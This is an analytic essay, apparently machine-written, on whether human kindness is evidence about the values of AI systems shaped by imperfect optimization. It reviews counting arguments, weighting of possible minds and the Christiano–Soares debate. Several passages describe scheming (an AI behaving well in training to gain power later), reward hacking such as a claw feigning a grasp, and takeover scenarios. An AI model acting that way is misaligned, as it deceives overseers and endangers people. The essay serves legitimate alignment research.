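# Whether humans are a representative sample of minds produced by imperfect optimization

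## The argument from human beings and the main objection to it

An optimization process searches among possible designs and keeps or strengthens the ones that score well by some criterion. Natural selection and AI training are both examples. "Imperfect" here means that the resulting mind may want something quite different from the criterion that shaped it. Humans are the best-studied minds with such a history, and few humans want everyone dead or would willingly bring that about. Some people infer that other minds with a similar history, including AI systems, will probably be like humans in this respect. Others reply that a single species is poor evidence about minds in general.

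The question comes up mostly in debates about whether AI could destroy humanity. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual reasoning before criticizing it. One step is that machine learning tends to leave a system with goals other than the ones its makers trained it towards, and that stray goals of this kind would probably be lethal to humanity. Humans bear on the second half of that step. Measured against natural selection, human goals are stray goals too, and most humans would still rather that everyone lived. As an argument in premises:

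1. Natural selection is an optimization process, and its criterion is reproductive success.
2. Kindness is no part of that criterion.
3. Natural selection nevertheless produced human minds, most of which are not omnicidal.
4. AI training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters, and so may other processes that produce minds: they select or adjust minds by a criterion without making the minds pursue it.
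5. So other minds that come out of imperfect optimization may well not be omnicidal either.

The argument is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if all its premises are true. Hardly anyone disputes premise 3. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known critics of the argument, write in *Human Values Are Contingent* that a large majority of people would choose for life on Earth to survive rather than end.

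Premise 2 needs qualification. "Kindness" here means giving at least a little weight to what weaker creatures want, even when they have no power. Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* traces human niceness to ancestors who had more children than their less kind siblings, presumably because kindness helped them form alliances. Selection therefore favoured some kindness as a means to offspring. The premise holds only in the sense that the criterion counts nothing but offspring, which makes regard for creatures who can never return a favour a by-product. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4, and about how high a probability "may well" can express when the evidence comes from one species.

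### How the two processes work

Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Biologists call these the Lewontin conditions. Suppose one individual in a thousand carries a gene variant that gives its carriers 1 percent more surviving offspring. In the simplest model, which leaves out chance, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1/999 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. After about 700 generations, half the population carries the variant. Long runs of such small changes built eyes and brains, and the only criterion at each step was how many copies of a variant survived. This criterion is called inclusive genetic fitness. It also counts the offspring of relatives whom an individual helps, since relatives share many of the same genes.

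AI training starts from a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. As Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues explain in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), programmers do not set the parameters by hand. They choose an objective, and an algorithm searches for parameters that score well on it. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. The network processes an example, and a formula, the loss, measures how bad the output was. Calculus then gives the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and the algorithm takes a small step the opposite way:

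θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the size of the step. If a language model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.20, a common loss formula yields −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. A step that raises the probability to 0.21 lowers the loss to about 1.56. Developers repeat such steps over enormous quantities of text.

Modern AI systems go through several rounds of training. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe the standard method as pretraining on a large dataset, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model according to people's judgements of its outputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability come increasingly from work after the initial training. An AI system is therefore shaped by several criteria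 in succession, often including human approval.

Another difference, noted in *Scheming AIs* (2023), is that natural selection works on genomes, which build brains that then learn values, while gradient descent alters the network itself. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes breeding as a closer match. Hendrycks (2024) argues in *Introduction to ML Safety* that finished AI models also meet the conditions for natural selection among themselves, because people copy, modify and imitate them and adopt the fitter ones. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) predicts that this would distort the AI population in ways hostile to human interests. Competition after training could therefore favour harmful minds even if training usually produced harmless ones.

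### What "imperfect" means

An optimization process can be extremely powerful and still be imperfect, in the sense that it selects or adjusts minds by a criterion without making them pursue that criterion. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. People designed the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap has no goal. Humans have goals, but inclusive genetic fitness is rarely one of them.

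Contraception is the standard example. Yudkowsky observes in his early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* that a creature that cared only about fitness would have sex only to reproduce and would not bother with sex that involved birth control. Yet 874 million of the 1.9 billion women of reproductive age use modern contraceptive methods, according to the WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2025). Some of that use may serve fitness, since avoiding unintended pregnancies lowers health risks, but people use contraception to have the number of children they want, which is seldom the largest number they could raise. Robert Wright argues in *The Moral Animal*, quoted by Econlib (2010), that selection worked mainly by making people love sex and then love the children who resulted. Those two attachments were enough for most of human history, until contraception broke the link between sex and having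 children.

Evolutionary psychologists describe people as adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers. People act on tastes and attachments that went along with fitness in the ancestral environment. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether you would agree to be killed now if something made from your atoms would then spread your genes as effectively as possible. Almost nobody would, though a true fitness-maximizer would accept. Soares grants that many people care a great deal about having children, so human goals are far from unrelated to fitness.

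The same gap can appear in a machine. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door happens to be red. The goals "reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same reward, so training does not distinguish them. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two goals lead to different behavior. Ngo and colleagues describe a similar real experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent still competently collected keys, though most of them were no longer useful.

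A designer can also choose the wrong criterion. In another example from Ngo and colleagues, human raters rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Natural selection had no designer with intentions that its criterion could fail to match, so the human case provides no evidence about errors of this kind.

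Pessimists about AI used evolution as evidence well before anyone used it against them. They did so because, as a character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* explains, human evolution is the only known example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence. Humans use contraception even though evolution selected them for reproducing, so pessimists conclude that a mind will not inherit the criterion that shaped it. Proponents of the argument from human beings accept this, but add that the values humans developed instead included some regard for others. Anyone who relies on evolution for the first conclusion needs a reason to reject the second.

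Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as limited evidence for either side, offering it as an analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. One case is enough to prove that a mind can depart from the criterion it was optimized for, and that such a mind can be harmless. But the argument's conclusion is about how often these things happen, which one case can't establish.

### One draw from a narrow region

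The main objection is that humans are only one example of what optimization produces, and that this example comes from a narrow region of mind design space. Mind design space is the set of all possible minds, arranged so that similar minds lie close together. *The Universe of Minds* (2014) reproduces Yudkowsky's map of this space, in which all of humanity fits in one tiny circle. Soares compares people who generalize from human minds to someone who knows only biology, sees that horses are the best vehicles around, and expects every powerful machine to be soft and edible.

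The objection contains two complaints that are easy to confuse. To illustrate the difference, suppose an urn holds 1,000 balls, some white and some black, and someone wants to know what share is white. White balls stand for minds that are not omnicidal. All the balls in the urn are the population, the set the person wants to draw a conclusion about, and the balls taken out are the sample.

One objection is that humans are too small a sample. Drawing one white ball from an urn proves that the urn is not entirely black, but leaves almost every other mixture possible. Shaking the urn and drawing more balls, returning each one afterwards, gives a better estimate. If the true share of white balls is p, the typical error in estimating it after n draws is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an urn that is half white, the error is 50 percentage points after one draw and 5 after a hundred.

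The other complaint is bias: the method of drawing favours some balls over others. Suppose nobody shook the urn. Of the top 100 balls 90 percent are white, of the 900 beneath them only 20 percent are, and the hand reaches no further than the top layer. The urn as a whole is 27 percent white. A hundred draws from the top will suggest a figure near 90 percent, give or take 3 points. Ten thousand draws will suggest 90 percent, give or take 0.3. The estimate has become very precise and is still wrong by 63 points. In symbols, if q is the share of white balls in the layer within reach, the expected squared error is

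(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n

and a larger n shrinks only the second term.

Counting eight billion mostly harmless people does not correct for bias in the sample, because they all come from the same small part of the range of possible minds. They also add little to the effective sample size, because they share one evolutionary history. Examining a mind from a very different part of that range would help address the bias, as would knowing how the parts came to differ. Bias can also arise after sampling, for example if every mind of a certain kind were discarded before anyone could observe it.

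Humans occupy a narrow region of mind design space, but that alone does not show whether kindness is more or less common there than elsewhere. A critic who treats this narrowness as a reason for pessimism has to explain why kindness would be unusually common in the human region.

### Who presses each side

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in an online exchange with Soares that because the only intelligent species anyone has observed shows some kindness, confidence that AI systems will have practically none needs strong support. He also doubts that humans are biased toward kindness as a sample, as critics suppose, because he thinks the pressures on humans to be unkind are at least as strong as those on AI systems. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

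*Human Values Are Contingent* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that humans are a special case because human kindness came from accidents of primate history. They compare someone who expects kindness in an AI to someone who has studied only biological arms and expects a robot arm to be full of blood. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1 percent of alien species cared about creatures unlike themselves, and they think kindness is much less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI than in an alien species.

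Others reject the comparison with evolution altogether. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists, among other critiques, Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. If the analogy fails completely, so does premise 4, and the pessimists' lesson from contraception loses its support.

### How to judge the dispute

A careful judge would first specify the trait and the population. Being kind is a different trait from merely not being omnicidal, and the mix of traits among all possible minds may be very different from the mix among the AI systems that companies are likely to train. The judge would then count the independent cases and work out what a single case can show, since that determines how much weight the objection about sample size deserves.

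Bias in the human sample takes longer to assess. Only a species that has not wiped itself out can hold this debate, so its members would find themselves alive and mostly harmless even if such species were rare. Anyone assessing the bias has to correct for this, and also has to ask whether the causes of human kindness were unusual. If many optimization processes share those causes, it matters much less that humans occupy a narrow region of possible minds.

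One can then look for more evidence in minds other than humans. Other social animals are an obvious place to start, although natural selection made them too and many are close relatives of humans. Trained AI systems are much more similar to the minds people are worried about. But they have learned from vast amounts of human writing, so any kindness they show may be partly copied from humans, and copied kindness is weaker evidence than kindness that developed independently.

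## Deciding which trait and which population are meant

Humans are typical mammals in having lungs but unusual in walking on two legs. Whether they are typical minds likewise depends on the trait, and also on the population of minds they are compared with. People who argue about human kindness often specify neither, and some disagree only because they have different traits or populations in mind.

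### Three grades of the trait

The least demanding trait that people infer from the human case is having no wish to exterminate others. Kindness is more demanding. Christiano measures it by the share of its resources that a mind would spend on helping weak creatures get what they want, and he has in mind shares from a millionth down to a trillionth. The most demanding trait is having good values, which a mind has if the future would be good once that mind got its way.

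A mind can be deadly without wanting to kill anyone. Builders who drain a marsh have nothing against the frogs in it, but the frogs still die. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, summarizes their thesis as the claim that AIs will similarly kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing alien objectives. Such an AI counts as omnicidal, because the word covers being willing to cause everyone's death as well as wanting to. The lack of a wish to kill therefore doesn't protect people unless the mind also has some kindness toward them.

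A mind can be kind and still be far from having good values. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, and use the example only to show how much damage one missing value could do. Christiano argues only that AI systems may care enough to make a trivial effort for humans, not that they will have good values. He thinks humans might not have to die if an AI gave them even a billionth of its resources.

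Humans provide much stronger evidence about some of these traits than others. The evidence is strongest on the wish to exterminate, which few people have. The philosopher David Thorstad adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that very few people seek total and permanent control over humanity, partly because most find the prospect unappealing, whatever their chances of success.

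Almost everyone who has disliked the idea of world domination was in no position to try it. Humans have mostly dealt with people who could retaliate, or whose relatives could, and whom they needed as farmers, soldiers and customers. Even a thoroughly selfish creature would often behave peacefully under those conditions. Where one group had far more power than another, as in many colonial conquests, the record includes slavery and genocide, and also campaigns by members of the stronger group to end them.

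The human case provides almost no evidence about good values, because nobody has ever observed a person, or humanity as a whole, with the power to remake the world unopposed. People also judge futures by human values, so humans would score fairly well almost by definition, and their score would not be evidence of how minds with other values would score.

### How humans treat weaker creatures

Kindness is the middle trait, and it can be checked against how humans have behaved. Their treatment of animals is a better test than their treatment of other humans, because animals cannot retaliate or bargain. Christiano claims that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures happen to exist. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is about $100 million.

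Actual spending exceeds Christiano's threshold. The UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* reports that $220 billion was spent in 2023 on "nature-based solutions", projects that protect or restore nature. That is about 0.2 percent of world output, or 2,000 times the threshold. Americans spent $7.4 billion on animal protection in 2022, according to Giving Compass' *Animal Grantmakers 25th Anniversary Report*, which is nearly 300 millionths of US output. Even spending on advocacy for farmed animals, a cause with few donors, exceeds the threshold. Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* puts it at $259.6 million a year across 211 organizations in 50 countries, between two and three millionths of world output.

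Much of this money is a poor measure of kindness, though. Christiano uses the word to mean caring whether the actual cows get what they want, not liking to have cows around. The nature-friendly measures that UN News (2026) lists include greening cities to keep them cooler and more pleasant for their citizens. Wardens sometimes shoot individual animals to protect a species. Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses outlived their economic usefulness because some people enjoy having them around. Enjoying horses is different from respecting their wishes. The sum for farmed animals is about 1/850 of the sum for nature, but it is the clearest evidence of kindness of the three, since the people who pay get little from the animals in return.

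The same species spends far more on activities that hurt animals. UNEP puts 2023 spending on activities that damage nature at $7.3 trillion, about 33 times the spending on protecting it. Farmed Animal Funders' *Beneath the Surface* estimates that people slaughter more than 100 billion farmed fish and 440 billion farmed shrimp a year, not counting chickens, pigs and cattle. Wildlife populations have fallen by 73 percent since 1970, according to UNEP. Most of those populations still exist, but humans have also wiped out whole species. Hunters killed the last Steller's sea cows within about thirty years of when the naturalist Georg Steller first encountered them in 1741.

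Hunters killed sea cows for meat, without intending to eliminate them, and no single crew could have saved the herd by holding back. Many people who would each give a little to keep a creature alive can still destroy it together, so a finding about individual minds isn't enough to predict what a population of them will do.

Christiano accepts that people kill cows, but claims that they do so when it meaningfully serves another goal, and would not do it for arbitrarily small reasons. On this reading, slight kindness limits how much a mind will give up to spare weak creatures. A mind that gives them a weight of one millionth will spare them if that takes less than roughly a millionth of its resources, and otherwise it may not. An AI with the resources of many stars could leave humanity the Earth by giving up far less than that, but an AI with only the Earth would have to give up much of what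 it has. Christiano himself fears deaths from rapid industrialization and conflict after an AI takeover, and slight kindness may be too weak to prevent either.

The record therefore supports Christiano's claim about the share of resources, but it offers little reassurance about treatment. If AI systems treated humans as humans treat other animals, humanity would probably survive, but some people would live in reserves, some would be kept as pets, and a great many would live in conditions that nobody would choose.

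### Soares's objection about pseudokindness

Soares denies that humans pass even the test of a millionth. He calls the trait "pseudokindness" because he thinks the word "kindness" has too many other associations, and he argues that what humans feel towards weaker creatures is something else. He might pay $5 to have the preferences of all fish satisfied, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to grow into creatures who understood friendship. Likewise, he guesses that humans who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship before simply giving it what it wanted.

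As the fish example shows, a mind may give an outcome a millionth of the weight in its preferences and still devote no resources to it, because it prefers a slightly different outcome that uses the same resources. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to conservation. Even devoted conservationists, given the power, might remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony, and so would not preserve nature as it exists. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

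Yudkowsky and Soares add that "people getting what they want" can mean many things. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the moral opinions of the 2020s. It might also decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. They offer these as illustrations, and don't predict that any AI will care about humans even this much.

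Christiano thinks this misdescribes how ordinary people help. Someone who found that the creatures hated the help would try something different. He says some utilitarians might fall into helping others in a way the recipients regard as no better than murder, but most people would avoid this by asking the recipients. Respecting the creatures' autonomy would prevent much of this harm, and it doesn't require working out what they would want if they were wiser. Soares replied that the danger is instead that creatures without very consistent preferences could agree to each step of a long series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

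Humans usually reshape the animals they keep. Breeders turned wolves into pugs, many of which struggle to breathe, and wild jungle fowl into broiler chickens. But a stronger party that is unsure how to help can also leave the weaker one alone. India forbids outsiders to land on North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have made it clear that they want no visitors, though the state could easily overwhelm them.

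The objection weakens any inference from human kindness to a good future more than it weakens an inference to survival, since creatures that someone has reshaped still exist. The exchange persuaded Soares to give a little more weight to the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans alive but warp them, and he thought the argument supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000.

### Three populations

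Even after the trait is fixed, "other minds" can mean all possible minds, intelligent minds that evolve on various planets, or minds that foreseeable training methods will produce. Christiano complained in the exchange that he couldn't tell whether Soares thought kindness was rare among aliens, or common among aliens and rare among AIs.

Humans are one of the intelligent species that natural selection has produced, so they are a sample of evolved minds, however small or biased. They also belong to the set of all possible minds, but no process drew them from it. They are not in the population of trained minds, so evidence from humans applies to that population only through what natural selection and training have in common, which is why premise 4 of the argument matters so much. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks the pressures behind animal minds and those behind language models are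 fundamentally different.

Trained minds are the population that matters for anyone worried about AI in the coming years. This population is the hardest of the three to reason about by thought alone, because its membership changes whenever developers change their methods, but it is also the only one researchers can sample at will.

### What Yudkowsky's diagram shows

Critics of the human example are often thinking of all possible minds, and they usually picture them using the map of mind design space that Yudkowsky published in 2008 in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. On that map, humanity is a dot inside an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which are smarter than people but still recognizably people. Around the ellipse is a larger region for the "posthuman" minds that transhumans might grow into. Both regions lie within a sphere of minds in general, which also includes AIs too odd to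 count even as posthuman. Natural selection is outside the sphere, in a wider space of optimization processes, because it designs complicated things without being a mind.

Yudkowsky drew the map to discourage people from asking what "AIs" will be like. He writes that any two AI designs might differ more from each other than a human does from a petunia, and he compares the term "AI" to a word that covers everything except ducks. He calculates that up to about 2 to the trillionth power different minds could be specified in a trillion bits or less. A claim that all minds do something therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does has as many chances to be true.

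This is a good argument against claiming that every mind is kind or that intelligence guarantees kindness, and an equally good one against claiming that no nonhuman mind is kind. Neither the drawing nor the calculation includes frequencies, so we can't tell from them how many of the other designs are kind or how often anything would build them. Yudkowsky concludes only that people should resist generalizing over the whole space of minds and should work out what a particular mind does from how it is made.

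### Why "most possible minds" needs a weighting rule

Statements about most minds go further than the diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that "most possible minds don't themselves endorse cosmopolitanism", by which they mean respect for values very different from one's own. That may be true, but "most" has no meaning here without a rule for weighting the possible minds.

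In an infinite collection, the share of members with a trait depends on the order of counting. In the usual order, half of the whole numbers are even. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, every number still appears exactly once, but only about a third of any long stretch is even. Capping the length of the programs at a trillion bits makes the collection finite, and one can then give every program the same weight. Equal weighting is still a choice, though, and nobody builds minds by picking programs at random.

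Equal weighting also gives different answers depending on what one treats as equal. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if the line joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if it passes at right angles through a random point on a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. Each method treats something different as equally likely, so the problem has no answer until someone specifies how the line is chosen.

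Similarly, training can be more likely to produce a harmless program even when most of the programs that would do well in it are omnicidal. Suppose that 1,000 programs would do well, of which 900 are omnicidal and 100 are not, and that training is 32 times as likely to arrive at any given harmless program as at any given omnicidal one.

| | Harmless | Omnicidal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | 100 | 900 |
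| Share if every program counts equally | 10% | 90% |
| Relative chance that training finds each one | 32 | 1 |
| Number multiplied by chance | 3,200 | 900 |
| Share of training runs that end there | 78% | 22% |

"Most programs that pass are omnicidal" and "most training runs produce a harmless program" are both true here. In general, with h harmless programs, m omnicidal ones, and each harmless program k times as likely to turn up, the harmless share of training runs is

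hk / (hk + m)

and the majority changes sides when k exceeds m/h, which is 9 in this case. Nothing in the formula favours optimists. If training were 32 times as likely to find each omnicidal program, only about 0.3 percent of runs would end well.

If training picked 20-bit strings at random, a program five bits simpler than another would be 32 times as likely to come up. A program that needs only 10 bits ignores the other 10, which can take any values, so 2^10, or 1,024, different strings run it. Only 2^5, or 32, strings run a program that needs 15 bits. Real training is much more complicated, but simple programs do seem to get a similar advantage.

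### The dispute over counting arguments

People have mostly argued about weighting in connection with scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power later for its own ends. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "counting argument". According to this argument, almost any long-term goal would give a schemer reason to behave well in training, whereas a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn the same reward. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that score well, so training should be expected to produce a schemer, other things being equal. The argument that most minds would be unkind has the same form.

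Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), on the AI Optimists blog. They began with a parody of it about networks that overfit, meaning they memorize their training examples and fail on everything else. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples, while one that generalizes has to do something specific. The parody concludes that there are "more" networks that overfit, so training should nearly always produce them.

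Belrose and Pope take their numbers from an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. After 992 training problems, the number of ways to answer the remaining ones has more than 430 million digits, and the proportion that gets at least half of them right is too small for ordinary software to compute. The network still learned to add. They also describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to be nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These bad solutions are often close to the good ones, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

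They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice because people make dice so that each face is equally likely. They also put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify a figure that low, so the estimate also rests on claims about what training favours. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

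Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who developed the idea of learned optimization, answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs, or settings of a network's parameters, instead of the input-output behaviours that result. An enormous number of programs carry out a simple rule such as addition, most of them padded with irrelevant material, as in the 20-bit example. The parody therefore fails, because a correct count gives reason to expect that networks will generalize.

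Steven Byrnes made the related point, in the comments beneath the essay, that counting and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument. He reasoned that a design that leaves its goal to chance is simpler than one that specifies helpfulness, just as "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and that there are far more bad ways to fill the blank than good ones. He conceded that counting gives negligible evidence of doom if one has other reasons to rule out AIs that understand their situation and scheme. But he was assuming very capable systems, and he thought one had to take it as given that such systems have these abilities.

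A later reviewer in the same discussion asked why counting possible generalizations still matters once they are weighted by simplicity, and pointed to a video game experiment. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds, the agent learned to get the coin, even though countless bizarre rules would have fitted those rounds equally well. Another participant answered that unwanted generalizations still vastly outnumber the wanted one under any reasonable weighting he could think of. Neither had a measurement that could settle the question for something as complicated as kindness.

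Researchers have started to measure weights of this kind. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that random parameters would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, at 1 in 10^360,000,000. Most parameter settings produce gibberish, so their behavior is nearly irrelevant to what a trained model does. They also found that networks that generalize badly occupy smaller regions of the space of settings. This fits what they call the volume hypothesis: among solutions that do well in training, those that occupy more of the space are more likely to turn up, and simple functions occupy more of it.

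That is good news only if the simple solution is also the kind one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that it may not be, because human values are full of exceptions and fine distinctions. A preference for simplicity could therefore lead training to a cruder substitute, even when the right behaviour would do best on the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise says that the biases of training determine which of many compatible goals a system ends up with. It rates the chance that this leads to undesirable long-term goals as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on those biases and on how people use the system.

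Thorstad finds the same trouble in a theorem about power. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most reward functions, it is better to keep one's options open than to shut down. They define "most" by shuffling rewards among the states of the world. In a very simple version, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it may settle in one of two places. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states. Shutting down is best in only two of them, so staying on is best for "most" reward functions.

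Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states, the highest reward falls there in 100 of every 102 shuffles, so "most" reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could accept this, in which case the danger is easy to remedy. Or the defender could reply that a sensible agent would see that all the dream states are much alike, but that reply gives up on counting states.

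He compares the shuffled rewards to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options gives him more bad ones without making him much more likely to choose one. That is true of him, but his values came from human genes and a human upbringing. The example shows that counting options is a bad way to predict what someone with established values will do, but not whether training instills similar values.

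Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens counting arguments to one common among creationists, who calculate that hardly any possible protein works and conclude that evolution could never have found one. In the discussion below *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, the author makes a gentler version of the comparison, suggesting that only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common because selection favours them. The author still accepts counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers train AI systems. A commenter who defended counting agreed that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the initial odds.

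Legs are common because they are useful, so the comparison helps the optimist only if training tends to reward kindness (or at least sparing people) or produce it as a by-product. This is a causal claim, which can't be established by counting possible minds.

Optimists sometimes rely on the principle of indifference too. A participant in the exchange between Christiano and Soares suggested that whether a mind is kind is a yes-or-no question, so someone who knows nothing should start at 50 percent. Belrose and Pope's objection applies fully here, because the same reasoning would give any event an even chance of happening. Splitting "unkind" into "indifferent" and "hostile" would lower the starting probability of kindness to a third, even though nobody had learned anything about minds. The starting probability has to come from some knowledge of the process that makes the minds before one can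 ask how far the single human case should move it.

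## Counting the cases and working out what one can show

More than eight billion people are alive, and most of them have some regard for creatures weaker than themselves. They might count as billions of pieces of evidence about how minds turn out, or as only one, depending on how much of that regard comes from causes they all share.

### Pope's case for counting each person

Quintin Pope, Belrose's co-author in the dispute over counting arguments, thinks that people who reason from human evolution are looking at the wrong process. Natural selection works on genomes, so it shaped human values only indirectly, by giving people a learning process and the reward circuitry that makes food or company feel good. A person's values then develop from these and from experience. Pope argues that anyone who knew all about a person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings would learn nothing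 more about that person's values from the history of natural selection.

Humans evolved only once, so there is only one example of natural selection's criterion leading to human values. But every person's values develop from reward circuitry and experience, and each person has slightly different circuitry and a different upbringing. Pope therefore counts each person as a separate data point.

He also thinks that human learning resembles AI training more closely than evolution does, partly because learning changes the brain itself. A genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or even a present-day network, and that number strongly affects how a system learns. Human learning is also easier to study, because researchers can watch people learn and run experiments on them, while they have to guess at the selection pressures of hundreds of thousands of years ago.

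Pope put rough weights on the evidence about how a mind's values relate to the criterion that shaped it. He gave about 60 percent to human learning, 4 percent to human evolution and 36 percent to everything else, including economics, microbial ecology, politics, game theory and machine learning results. He said he had not considered these figures very deeply. In a later note, he wrote that he had moved a lot of weight to current machine learning results after learning more about deep learning theory, but he gave no new figures.

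He admits that all human learning lies in a tiny region of the space of possible minds, and that this greatly limits what we can learn from it about AI. He claims only that human evolution, as a single run, covers an even smaller part of the range of optimization processes.

Comparing people, even billions of them, can only show the effects of things that differ among them. Pope observes that someone who grew up with dogs and loved them probably doesn't want a future without dogs. Some children grow up with dogs and others don't, so comparing them could show whether early affection leads to later concern. But no child grows up without human reward circuitry. If that circuitry is what makes people kind, no comparison among people will show how often minds with very different circuitry turn out kind.

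One of Pope's readers asked him about a snake with human intelligence that grows up in human society and takes chemistry with human classmates. Pope agreed that the snake would probably learn to value very different things, because it would lack human-like reward circuitry. The reader replied that evolution therefore accounted for all of the difference. Pope's weights measure how useful each kind of evidence is for predicting AI, not how much each process contributes to human values, so this reply doesn't refute them. But it does count against treating the classmates as independent draws, because they all share the reward circuitry that the snake lacks.

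Even the values people learn aren't independent from one person to the next. Another reader noted that people learn from surroundings that other people have shaped, so a kind generation can teach the next to be kind.

People vary widely in kindness. Some devote their lives to animals, while others torment them. Halving a group of about a thousand people ten times, keeping the kinder half each time, leaves the kindest person, so a modest amount of selection can find someone much kinder than average. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a kind machine, but it doesn't show how often kindness appears when nobody is trying to produce it.

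### Effective sample size

Surveys of schoolchildren raise the same problem. Pupils in one class share a teacher and a neighbourhood, so a researcher learns less from the thirtieth pupil in a class than from the first pupil at another school. Statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the related ones.

Suppose that each observation has variance σ², and that any two members of the same group have a correlation of ρ. The average of n members then has a variance of

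(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent draws the variance would be σ² divided by the number of draws. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Thirty pupils from one class, with ρ at 0.1, are worth about eight independent pupils. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ and then hardly changes. For eight billion people it comes to:

| Correlation between members of a species (ρ) | Effective sample size |
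|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Doubling the human population would change none of these figures noticeably.

In this setting, ρ is the share of the total variation in kindness that comes from differences between species rather than within them. Estimating it requires examining more than one species. For example, 95 percent of the members of every intelligent species might be kind, or the figure might be 95 percent in half the species and 5 percent in the rest. Someone who observed only their own, mostly kind species would see the same thing in either case. But ρ is 0 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, so eight billion members of that species would count as eight billion independent draws in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

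People share their evolutionary history and much of their culture, so ρ could easily be high. It is safer to count the species as one draw.

### What one success can rule out

Let θ be the share of evolved intelligent species that are kind, which is also the chance that one picked at random is kind. Picking a kind species is 1.8 times as likely if θ is 90 percent as if it is 50 percent, so doing so is weak evidence for the higher figure. But it is 500 billion times as likely if θ is 50 percent as if it is one in a trillion. Someone who was 99.9 percent sure that θ was one in a trillion, and thought it was otherwise 50 percent, should then put the odds against one in a trillion at about 500 million to one.

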